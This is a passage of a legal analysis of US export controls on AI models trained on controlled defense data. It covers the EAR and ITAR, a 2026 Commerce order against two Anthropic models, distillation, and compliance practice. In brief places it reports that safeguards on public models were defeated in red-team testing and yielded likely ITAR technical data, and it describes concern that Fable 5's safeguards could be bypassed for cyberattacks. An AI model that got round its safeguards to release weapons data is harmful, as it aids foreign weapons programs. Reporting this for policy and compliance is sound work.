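Individual Americans working abroad have the same problem. In January 2020, DDTC published 14 answers to common questions about registration and authorization for US persons who provide defense services abroad, according to WorldECR's *New US guidance on defence services abroad* (2020). An American data scientist who joins the Dutch radar company may therefore need approval to do the job, even if they bring no files from home.

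The definition also applies inside the contractor's building. Coaching the Dutch engineer in how to repair the radar is assistance to a foreign person, so it can still fall under the definition even if the engineer never sees the drawings. An application for the engineer should describe the work as well as the data.

The EAR do not generally require a license to help foreigners with controlled items. However, they restrict Americans anywhere in the world from supporting certain activities, including weapons of mass destruction programs, and the 2025 guidance on training AI models for Chinese companies warns of similar risks.

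### Staff access under EU, UK and Canadian law

Other countries mostly control where information goes and pay less attention to the nationality of the person who sees it. The EU's dual-use regulation applies when someone sends technology outside the EU or makes it available electronically to people there, so showing a dual-use drawing to a Brazilian engineer in a Rotterdam office does not normally require a license. Some technical assistance to a visiting resident of a non-EU country does require one, chiefly when it concerns weapons of mass destruction or military uses in embargoed countries. British law also focuses on transfers out of the country, but it covers transfers inside the United Kingdom if the sender knows they will support weapons of mass destruction abroad. Canada comes closest to the American approach for military items. Its Controlled Goods Program requires companies to register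 before they examine, possess or transfer listed goods and technology, and to assess the security risk of employees with access.

These systems can conflict with the ITAR. WSGR notes that a European manufacturer of ITAR-controlled products may be unable to ask its staff about their citizenship without breaking EU or local human rights law, even though the ITAR require it to know. State's exemption for employees from NATO, EU and certain other countries only partly resolves the conflict, because the employer still has to establish that an employee has no other nationality. If the radar contractor shares its drawings or its model with a Dutch partner, the partner has to satisfy both Dutch employment law and the American rules.

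## Whether querying or publishing a model is an export

The contractor could keep the radar model on a server in Ohio and let its Dutch partner's technicians query it through a web page, without sending them the drawings or the model file. Or it could post the weights on a public site, as the developer of its base model did, for anyone to download.

Each reply gives the technicians information, and an account lets them get more replies from a model that never leaves Ohio. Posting the weights lets anyone keep a working copy of the model. The contractor might be able to open an account without approval but still need approval for some of the replies.

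### Answers

Suppose a Dutch technician asks for a tolerance and the model gives the figure on the drawing. The contractor has then sent technical data to the Netherlands, much as if an employee had emailed it. The figure came from the contractor's own unpublished file, so the contractor cannot claim that it was public or that the model worked it out from textbooks.

A general chatbot is a harder case, because its developer may never have held a controlled drawing. The Law Reform Institute, an American policy group, argues in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that the chatbot's answers can be exports too. A missile schematic from a chatbot is as useful to a foreign weapons program as a leaked one, and the Institute points out that neither the definition of technical data nor that of technology depends on whether an engineer or a model wrote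 the information.

The institute tested whether this happens in practice with an ITAR expert who had done commodity jurisdiction analyses for DDTC. They tried publicly available models from four leading US developers on several categories of the Munitions List. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category. The institute has not named the categories, to avoid showing people how to get around the ITAR.

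This proof of concept shows that such answers occur but not how often, and nobody tested their accuracy by building anything from them. Accuracy also matters legally, because a wrong tolerance is hard to call "required" for making a part. The published account does not describe how the expert checked that the information was not already public, and a developer would dispute that point first. However, the testers asked only straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. A determined user could probably get more, since the institute cites research in which professional testers defeated such safeguards more than 70 percent of the time.

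#### Public sources

Developers train their models largely on public text, and neither regime controls public information. The institute accepts that many answers are uncontrolled for this reason. But it argues that a model can combine scattered facts into something no source contains, and that a fact from an ordinary website may be "published" under the EAR without being in the ITAR's "public domain". It adds that a reply to one user is not publication, since only that user sees it.

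That last point is correct, but the privacy of the reply matters only when the information is new. If the fact is already in a library book, the exclusion applies however the user got it. The institute's case against general chatbots therefore depends mostly on how often they produce new and correct information about weapons, which its tests did not measure. Its point about websites adds some cases under the ITAR.

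#### The exporter

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The ITAR do not expressly define the term. A foreign user who queries the model is the recipient, so the institute concludes that the exporter is the company that developed and runs the model. That company decides who gets an account and which questions the model refuses. Because civil liability is strict, the company would not automatically escape responsibility if a user tricked the model into answering.

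A developer could argue that the user caused the release, as a hacker does under Commerce's 2016 rule, but the comparison is poor when the company has opened its service to the public and the user has only typed a clever question. The developer has a better defense when the user supplied the information. If a German engineer pastes in a design and asks the chatbot to check the arithmetic, the developer resembles a company that rents out computers. That resemblance is lost if the engineer asks for a design and the model supplies one. Many long conversations include both kinds of exchange.

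Even a willing developer would struggle to comply. The same answer might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, be a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. Users can also lie about their location and identity. Blocking every subject on both control lists would make the models far less useful for ordinary engineering and research, while Chinese developers' models would still answer the same questions. The institute asks the agencies to set strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest, taking into account what foreign models already provide.

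That is sensible policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law already covers these answers. If the law does cover them, leading developers may be making unlicensed exports every day, and neither agency appears to have penalized any of them for it.

### Access through the cloud

Most customers use a commercial model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on the developer's servers. Before June 2026, Commerce's position on such arrangements came mainly from three advisory opinions about cloud computing.

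In 2009 BIS concluded that renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider also does not become the exporter of whatever the customer calculates. In 2011 BIS applied the same reasoning to staff, concluding that a provider that is not the exporter of its customers' data does not need deemed-export licenses merely because foreign administrators maintain the system. In a 2014 opinion, BIS concluded that letting customers use software over the internet without downloading it does not export the software.

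Mayer Brown summarizes the three opinions as a rule that remote access to cloud-based software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have widely relied on the opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

The condition about technology matters for the radar model because a technician who queries the model gets back the contractor's figures, while a customer who runs a spreadsheet on someone else's server gets back the customer's own. Opening the account would not export the weights, but a reply containing Commerce-controlled technology would be an export of that technology.

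The opinions also cover only Commerce's rules. If the radar part is on the Munitions List, the contractor has to consider whether giving Dutch technicians a repair tool is a defense service, which can require approval even when no technical data leaves the country. It should resolve that question with DDTC before opening any accounts.

### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5, which it had released to the public days earlier, and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Lutnick required a license before any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He gave no reasons and warned of civil and criminal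 penalties.

This was an is-informed letter, a BIS notice telling one company that it needs a license for a specified item or transaction. Such a letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but none had covered every foreign person in the world.

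Lutnick relied on the 2018 export control act's provision for interim controls on emerging technology and on section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Officials were concerned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had shown it only a narrow weakness, and that other public models were equally capable.

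The order did not depend on the data Anthropic had used to train the models. Lutnick identified the models by name, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global reported. BIS could presumably send the contractor a letter about its model without asking about the drawings.

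#### Shutdown and withdrawal

Anthropic turned both models off worldwide the same day because it could not block only foreign users. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time, was among those that lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On June 26 Lutnick eased the requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick had found the safeguards on Mythos 5 adequate for organizations listed in an annex, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

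Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Steptoe reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Commerce's AI testing center also tested a new safety filter.

Kessler told the House committee that BIS did not have other departments review the letter, as it does with license applications, and was not required to. Kessler added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary system for showing new models to the government. That summer, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about twenty organizations approved by the White House, without any export order against it.

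#### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Its product ran on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, whom the order covered directly. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the 2018 export control act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which underlies most American sanctions, and the general statute on how agencies make decisions.

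Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, confirms this. No court in that case decided whether access to a model is an export.

Legion would have struggled in any event. Congress has exempted Commerce's export decisions from ordinary court review, as FedEx found, so the argument based on the general statute was weak from the start. Legion's better chance was to show that Commerce had plainly gone beyond the 2018 act.

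### The case for controlling access

The government's best argument is that a foreign intelligence service able to question a capable model gets much of what it would gain by stealing the weights, without having to buy the computers to run them. Commerce could leave access open if the model's safeguards blocked the dangerous answers, but if they don't, the only reliable way to stop those answers is to stop access.

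Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he pointed out that a ban on all foreign access would have to rest on this preventive reasoning, and therefore on the disputed question of whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough. Officials also presented the letter as a last resort. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

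#### Copying by distillation

Commerce could also argue that access lets a customer copy the model. In distillation, a developer sends a trained model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model learns to respond similarly without having the original's weights. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order notes Anthropic's warning that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted abilities from its models this way.

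Collecting a model's answers to train a competing one costs little. Steptoe gives Fable's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a competitor that sent a million questions of 100 tokens each and received answers of 500 tokens each would pay $1,000 for the questions and $25,000 for the answers. It would still have to choose good questions, train its own model and avoid having its accounts closed, but $26,000 is far less than the cost of developing the original.

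Distillation could also carry controlled information out of the radar model. If the partner's technicians asked 50,000 questions about the part and the partner trained its own model on the replies, the new model might reproduce the tolerances. The contractor would then have exported technical data in many separate replies, and the question of whether controlled data can be recovered from a model would apply to the partner's model too.

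#### The critics' replies

Critics answer the distillation argument with Commerce's own rules, under which neither potential access to technology nor sharing object code with a foreign employee is a deemed export. The argument also covers users who copy nothing, such as a Canadian lawyer who asks Fable to summarize a contract. The risk of copying supports limits on high-volume accounts and suspect customers, but gives little reason to require a license for everyone who isn't American.

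The letter also fits the text of the cited powers poorly. Section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of named countries, yet Lutnick applied it to people from all countries, including Canada. He named no item that the models related to, though the definition of technology requires one. Rozenshtein thought Commerce might avoid the access problem by treating individual answers as technology, since an answer about attack tools could be necessary for developing or using them. The Harvard essay replies that the letter covered the models and did not mention particular answers.

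Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress objected to the procedure in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires for emerging technologies, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the requirement lifted.

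Others objected to the order on policy grounds. Writers at R Street, a free-market think tank, argued that all software has flaws that need patching, and that the government had taken a useful tool from people who defend computer systems. Some critics suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had earlier declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). That ruling did not concern the export order.

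Commerce had other options. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could list models by published technical criteria in 0Y521, a holding category for items that have no entry yet, so that every developer would know which models were controlled. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the Harvard essay expresses doubt that this power would have supported the June order. IEEPA, the law behind those sanctions, exempts "informational materials", a term that may include a model's answers.

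#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export control act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, an authority that critics believe BIS lacked in June. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending on June 30.

Critics treat the bill as evidence that existing law does not cover remote access, since Congress would have no reason to grant BIS a power it already had. A pending bill is weak evidence by itself, because legislators sometimes confirm existing powers, but it is more persuasive alongside three opinions in which BIS reached the same conclusion. BIS's November 2026 rule on advanced chips also supports this reading, since it limits remote access by licensing shipments of hardware.

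If the bill passes, BIS will be able to require a license before a foreign person logs in to a controlled item. The radar contractor will still have to work out whether its model is a controlled item.

The June letter bound only Anthropic, and BIS has not withdrawn its cloud opinions. A company offering an ordinary Commerce-regulated model can still rely on them, though a letter could quickly change its position.

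### Publishing the weights

If the contractor posts the radar model for anyone to download, it might argue that the weights are now public, so the rules no longer apply. The two regimes treat this argument very differently.

#### Under the EAR

Posting technology on a public website generally takes it outside the EAR, and the company needs no permission beforehand. Suppose the radar part is on the Commerce list and the contractor designed it with its own money. Under the EAR, the contractor could post the drawings or a model trained on them, even if exporting that model to one Dutch customer the day before would have needed a license.

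That holds only if the contractor was free to publish. Defense contractors often work from customers' drawings under agreements that forbid disclosure. If the weights can reproduce a customer's plating recipe, posting them discloses the recipe without permission, and BIS has left open whether that counts as publication. A contractor that fine-tuned a model on both its own drawings and a customer's cannot separate the two by choosing which weights to post.

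The terms of the download matter too, because the exclusion requires that the public be able to pass the material on without restriction. If the contractor makes each person apply for the file and promise not to share it, it has probably not published the weights. Every approved download by a foreign person is then an ordinary export, and the contractor needs a license if the weights' classification requires one.

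The status of a drawing is less clear when people can recover it from posted weights only with difficulty, because neither definition covers information that is present in a public file but hard to extract. If a plain question brings out the tolerance, the contractor has in effect made the tolerance public along with the file. If recovery takes a specialist attack, the drawing is hard to describe as "available to the public". The weights could then be published while the drawing remained controlled, and a company that extracted the drawing and emailed it abroad might still need a license.

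#### Under the ITAR

State takes a much stricter position and requires approval before anyone publishes technical data. If the radar weights are technical data, posting them without that approval would be an unlicensed export to every country where someone can download them, including China, and the weights would still be controlled afterward.

State has acted on this view before. In 2013 it told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take files for 3D-printed guns off its website while officials decided whether the ITAR covered them. The company removed the files and later sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court declined to stop State from enforcing its position while the case continued, and the parties settled in 2018 without a ruling on the constitutional question. Unlike the radar contractor, the company could not argue that its files were something other than technical information, because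 a drawing of a gun part is plainly information about that part.

If the contractor wants to publish the model, it can ask the responsible agency to approve unlimited release. The reviewer will want to know what the model can reproduce, so the contractor should test this before applying. If the weights are not technical data, because nobody can recover the drawings from them and the model serves no military purpose, the ITAR do not apply and the contractor needs no approval from the State Department.

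People who later use a published model face the same problem. Suppose an American software company downloads the posted radar model, builds a product on it and gives a copy to an Indian colleague. In State's view, the weights are still technical data if nobody approved their release, so the company has made an export. It could not safely argue that it didn't know, because the knowledge condition that State proposed in 2015 never took effect. A company that builds on open models usually cannot see the training files, and the developer may not have kept a record of them.

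Publishing a model by mistake is nearly irreversible because, as Khawam writes, developers lose control of model weights once they are published. The contractor can close a technician's account, but it cannot recall copies of the weights that other people have made.

### The First Amendment

The constitutional objection to export controls is strongest when they restrict publication. A rule that requires a license to publish is a prior restraint, because the government must approve speech before the public can hear it. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, but this presumption helps a developer only if posting weights counts as speech.

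#### Whether weights are speech

The argument that the First Amendment protects models begins with a 2000 ruling on the export rules for encryption, in which a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A contributor to Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, goes further and argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a claim to be treated as "pure speech". If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

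*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that model weights are not comparable to source code, because people write and read source code to explain things to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies similar reasoning to chatbot answers. A chatbot can express an opinion that neither the user nor anyone at its developer holds, so its answer is not well understood as one human communicating with another. The article still accepts that some laws on AI systems could be unconstitutional.

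Nobody would post the radar adapter's 131,072 numbers to make a point, and another engineer could not learn anything by reading them, which supports Rozenshtein. But an engineer can learn the tolerances by querying the model, and a drawing of the same part would clearly communicate information. As the drawings become easier to recover from the weights, the contractor has a better claim that posting the weights communicates something, and the government has a stronger reason to control them.

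#### Licensing even if weights are not speech

A license requirement can raise constitutional problems even if the First Amendment doesn't protect a model's weights. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still regard restrictions on open release or API access as a prior restraint by an administrative agency. Stopping a developer from offering a model also affects what users can write and read with that model.

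In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) treats the status of weights as unclear and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. In other licensing cases, these protections have included clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a court. The June order had none of them, and Lutnick gave no reasons, end date or test for Anthropic to meet.

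Courts have been far more willing to uphold controls on weapons information. In 2012 a federal appeals court affirmed engineer Chi Mak's conviction for trying to send Navy technical data to China. It rejected a First Amendment challenge to the ITAR because it saw the controls as aimed at national security, not at the ideas expressed. Mak was trying to pass documents privately to a foreign government, so the decision does not settle whether State may require approval before someone publishes.

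The government's case would be strongest against a model that readily outputs unpublished military drawings and weakest against a general model posted with published training data. A contractor that posted the radar weights and relied on the First Amendment would probably face the stronger case. It would also be raising that defense after the export, and its civil liability would not depend on whether it believed the Constitution protected the posting.

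## Compliance practice at defense contractors and AI labs

The binding rules cover controlled technical drawings, the computers that hold them and the people who see them. Companies have to decide for themselves how to treat a model fine-tuned on those drawings, mostly from lawyers' advice and by analogy with older kinds of technical files.

### Sorting files with software

At ten minutes a file, checking the contractor's 4,000 radar files would take one person about 670 hours, so the contractor might want to give the job to a language model. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, describes an informal test of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a similar task. Researchers asked the model which Commerce entry covered various items. It combined definitions with list entries, converted units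 correctly and identified a chipmaking machine from its name. However, the short descriptions made the task easier than real files would, and in one case the model pointed out that the figures in the question matched a threshold in the rules.

IAPS puts the acceptable error rate at zero and points out that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so software saves no labor if a person has to check every answer. A contractor can still save time by letting the software restrict files but not clear them. In the "Radar engineering" folder, it might flag all 2,500 radar drawings and notes and the 400 civil drawings as possibly controlled. Staff would then spend about 180 hours reviewing only the remaining 1,100 catalogs, standards and price lists. If the software wrongly flags a catalog, the contractor loses a little training data.

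The screening model has to run on a system to which the drawings can lawfully be sent. An employee who pastes a drawing into a public chatbot to ask whether it is controlled may have exported it by doing so.

### Treating the model like its most restricted input

The simplest internal policy is to give a model the same status as the most restricted file in its training set. This follows the carry-forward rule for classified documents, although no export regulation requires it for unclassified data. The policy's main advantage is that the company doesn't have to prove that nobody can extract the controlled data from the model. If someone later discovered a new extraction attack, earlier transfers would not become violations, because the company would have made them only with approval.

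If the contractor trains one model on the whole folder, the 2,500 radar files determine its status, and everyone who could have used a less restricted model loses access. The Dutch engineer, for example, can't use it even for help with the supplier catalogs. The restriction also applies to whatever the company makes from the model, such as checkpoints, compressed copies and smaller models trained on its answers. Removing the drawings from the folder later does not lift the restriction, since the company would have to retrain the model without them.

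"Most restricted" can also be hard to determine, because export controls cannot all be ranked on a single scale. Technology under one ECCN may need a license for India but not Japan, while a customer's approval for another set of drawings may allow only named Japanese staff to see them. A model trained on both should carry both sets of limits. After a few such projects, only a handful of US employees may be able to use the model.

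Over-restriction is already expensive in defense work. Industry groups told the Defense Department in 2026 that unclear or improper markings of controlled unclassified information (CUI) were among the biggest causes of cost and confusion in its cybersecurity program, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log of developments kept by the compliance vendor Secureframe. One reason is that prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, impose the rules on subcontractors that never handle CUI. Labeling every AI model as controlled would cause similar cost and confusion.

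A better policy is to apply the strict label by default and let a named export official lower it based on evidence. That evidence would include the list of training files, the results of extraction tests and, in doubtful cases, a government ruling.

### Separate environments, adapters and retrieval

The radar contractor could train two models. One would be trained on the catalogs and published standards and be open to all staff. The other would also be trained on the drawings and run on separate servers that only US persons can use or administer.

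Defense companies and their suppliers already use open-weight models. Meta announced in November 2024 that Lockheed Martin had added Meta's Llama models to its internal platform, the AI Factory, for work such as writing code and analyzing data. The same month, Scale AI, a data and software company, introduced Defense Llama, which it had fine-tuned on material including military doctrine and the law of war. Scale offered the model only inside controlled US government environments. Much military doctrine is public, so this restriction does not prove that Scale considers the weights export-controlled, but it means Scale does not have to settle that question for foreign users.

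Isolation costs money, so companies try to keep the separate environment small and use it for more than one purpose. In *Handling ITAR and Export Control Data*, a training session by an accounting firm and a law firm, Reynolds and Bakies teach contractors to define one environment that meets both the CUI and the ITAR requirements, and to use ITAR exemptions that let certain foreign employees work in it.

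Keeping the adapter separate from the base model makes isolation cheaper, because one server can hold a public base model and load the radar adapter only for authorized users. The software must check each user's status before it loads the adapter. The arrangement fails if the software stores an answer written for a US engineer and later serves it to a foreign colleague who asks the same question. Merging the adapter into the base weights also ends the separation, so a company that relies on keeping them separate should restrict who can run the merge command.

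Retrieval lets the company apply a different rule to each document. With the aircraft switch report, the system could search the shared housing drawing for the Dutch engineer and leave out the plating recipe and the launcher repair steps. A model fine-tuned on the whole report cannot reliably withhold those parts, because nobody can tell which weights hold which passage. Retrieval also lets the company correct a mistake by deleting a file.

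A retrieval system has to filter documents by the user's permissions before it searches, because a model that has already read a forbidden passage may repeat it. The contractor should also protect the search index as carefully as the drawings. The index stores each passage as a list of numbers, and Cornell researchers showed in 2023 that they could recover 92 percent of short passages exactly from such numbers.

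Fine-tuning can still teach a model the contractor's drawing conventions and preferred format for repair procedures, which a few retrieved passages convey poorly. The contractor could fine-tune on invented parts and use retrieval for the real figures. The adapter would then contain no real tolerances, although it might still count as software made for a defense article.

### What the Defense Department requires of the system

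A contractor that trains on drawings made under a Defense Department contract also has to meet the department's cybersecurity rules. (The department now also calls itself the Department of War, and its recent documents use that name.)

#### The contract clause

The main rule is DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Defense Department's purchasing rules. It protects "covered defense information", which includes controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as export-controlled drawings, that a contractor receives or creates while performing the contract. The clause generally does not cover parts the company designed with its own money.

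The contractor must apply the 110 security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171 to the systems that hold the information. The requirements include access control, logging, encryption and staff training. The contractor must report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours and keep images of the affected computers for at least 90 days. An outside cloud provider that stores the information must meet security standards equivalent to the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services.

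A server that trains a model on covered drawings processes them, so the clause applies to that server regardless of what the finished weights contain. The clause does not mention weights, and if a thief copies only the adapter file, whether the contractor must report the theft depends on whether the adapter can reproduce covered information. The 72-hour reporting deadline is too short for careful extraction tests, so the contractor should decide in advance to treat the theft of a checkpoint as reportable.

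Complying with the clause does not make a system ITAR-compliant. FedRAMP Moderate sets no citizenship requirement for the provider's staff, so a contractor could satisfy the clause with a cloud service whose foreign administrators can read the drawings. The contractor has to require US-person staffing, or encryption that keeps the administrators out, in a separate contract term.

#### CMMC

For years contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance with the 110 requirements. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program was supposed to change that. Its first phase began in November 2025 and requires self-assessments. The second phase, due on November 10, 2026, would have added assessments by accredited outside firms.

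On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended the second phase of CMMC, citing cost and a shortage of assessors, and appointed a task force to review the program. According to Secureframe, outside certification costs a small firm about $593,800 and self-assessment about $388,600 by the government's figures, and there were roughly 100 approved assessors for more than 120,000 small businesses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that by September the department was working through over 1,100 industry responses. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

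During the pause, program offices can require only self-assessments. Covered drawings fall under Level 2, which requires the contractor to assess itself against all 110 requirements every three years and a company official to affirm compliance every year. The contractor may leave some requirements unmet if it meets them within 180 days. The department can still send its own assessors.

Large contractors can ask for more than the government does. In April 2026 L3Harris Missile Solutions told suppliers that handle CUI on its programs to submit proof of Level 2 certification by July 30, where the main contract required it, and said it would exclude those that did not qualify. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers that attest to Level 2, including by self-assessment, skip a separate risk questionnaire. After the pause, RTX told suppliers to keep meeting their existing contract terms until a formal amendment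 changed them. Secureframe collected these notices, which concern suppliers' computer systems in general. A small firm that fine-tunes a model on Lockheed drawings would have to include the training servers in its assessment, which gives it a financial reason to use few of them.

The pause has no announced end. Until November 9, 2028, the current clause instructions let program offices decide contract by contract whether to require a CMMC level, according to Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028*. After that date, contracting officers must include the CMMC clause whenever a contractor's systems will handle covered information. A separate proposal from June 2026 would extend CUI protection to nearly all federal contractors. It uses a newer revision of the NIST requirements than the defense rules do, so a company with both civilian and defense customers may have to meet both versions.

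#### Cloud impact levels

The Defense Department sorts the cloud services it buys into impact levels. Level 2 covers information cleared for public release and other low-risk data, Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), Level 5 covers more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026), published by Knox Systems, which sells compliant hosting, lists export-controlled technical data among the kinds of CUI at Level 4.

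Whether these levels apply depends on the customer. If the radar contractor uses the repair assistant on its own system, the contract clause governs and FedRAMP Moderate is enough. If it sells the assistant to the Navy as a cloud service that will hold CUI, the Navy must choose a service with a Level 4 or 5 authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency. FedRAMP Moderate alone qualifies a service only for Level 2.

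Level 5 has included staffing limits for some time. The *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*, which covers an early edition of the department's cloud security guide, lists a new restriction to US citizens and a paragraph on "ITAR" clouds. A citizens-only rule is stricter than the ITAR's US-person test. A provider's Level 5 approval is therefore useful evidence about who runs the service, but it does not establish which of the contractor's own employees may log in.

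### Technology control plans

A technology control plan is a set of written procedures for keeping controlled information from unauthorized people. Federal rules on classified contracts generally require one when a company with a security clearance employs or hosts foreign nationals. According to the ITAR, including a plan speeds up license applications from such companies. For other companies, a plan is usually recommended rather than required. *Regulating AI* (2023), an article by the lawyer Stephanie Siegmann in Export Compliance Manager, urges defense contractors that work with AI to have adequate plans, because the ITAR can cover AI tools for radar, jamming and electronic warfare even though the Munitions List does not mention "artificial intelligence".

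Plans differ in format but usually cover similar ground. Adapted to the radar model, one might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it would contain for the radar model |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | The name of an export official who can stop a training run or a release |
| Inventory | Drawings, training examples, checkpoints, adapters, logs, search indexes and marked test results, each with its classification |
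| Physical security | A locked room for the servers, and screens that visitors cannot see |
| Information security | Separate accounts and storage, US-held encryption keys, and no automatic copying to other regions |
| Personnel | Each person's status, the files that person may open, and any license that allows it |
| Training | A briefing that explains why an error message or sample output can be technical data, with a signed acknowledgment |
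| Monitoring | Regular review of access logs and of a sample of the model's answers |
| Closeout | Who deletes or archives the weights when the project ends, and who cancels access |

The inventory is the part that differs most from an ordinary plan. A plan written for paper drawings or a shared drive would list the drawings but not the checkpoint folder, which may hold dozens of copies of the weights. The closeout step also matters because an engineer's forgotten copy of an adapter remains usable for years.

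The personnel list can also create legal trouble. Steptoe warns that restricting jobs solely by national origin or citizenship can violate anti-discrimination law. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks discriminated against non-citizens, including by demanding foreign passports from newly hired permanent residents. A contractor may ask staff for the information it needs to decide who can access controlled files, but it should keep that check separate from hiring and employment paperwork. It should not advertise the radar job as open to "US citizens only" merely because of the ITAR.

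Monitoring becomes harder when software agents open files. When an agent searches drawings through a shared account, the log shows only the account's name, so nobody can tell afterward which employee received the answer. Kiteworks' *ITAR, AI Agents, and Controlled Technical Data* advises companies to link every access to a specific authorized US person. Kiteworks sells software for this purpose, and it overstates the text of the regulations when it claims that the ITAR require such records. The advice is still sound, because without these records a company will struggle to show that no foreign person saw a drawing.

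### AI labs

AI developers face the same rules from the other side, since their customers may want to put controlled information into their models.

#### Government versions and government clouds

Some labs offer separate products for government agencies. In January 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies can run in their own Microsoft cloud environments. That June, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies whose staff work with classified information. These products restrict who can use the model, but that doesn't determine whether its weights are technical data.

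Most defense customers reach the labs' models through a cloud provider. Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models gained approval at Levels 4 and 5, according to Microsoft (2025), and then at Level 6, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft's Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). Amazon offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service in GovCloud, its separate regions for government work. It obtained Level 4 and 5 approval for Claude and Llama models, and in June 2026 for OpenAI and NVIDIA models, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

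The approvals name particular models, so a contractor has to check the exact version it plans to use. In one newsletter, for example, AWS announced that Claude Opus 4.8 was available in GovCloud and listed newly approved models separately. The contractor should also confirm that the approval covers fine-tuning the model as well as asking it questions, and ask where the provider stores the training files and the finished weights.

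A large advantage of fine-tuning in a government cloud is that the lab's foreign researchers never see the radar drawings, so the lab doesn't need to work out their nationalities for this purpose. Bedrock trains a private copy of the model for each customer and does not show the customer's data to the model's developer. The contractor and the cloud provider have to control access.

#### Contract terms

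Consumer services often exclude controlled data. OpenAI's general terms of use, as revised in December 2024, bar users from entering material that needs a government license for release or export. An employee who pastes a controlled radar drawing into a personal ChatGPT account would break that term even if no foreign person ever saw the drawing.

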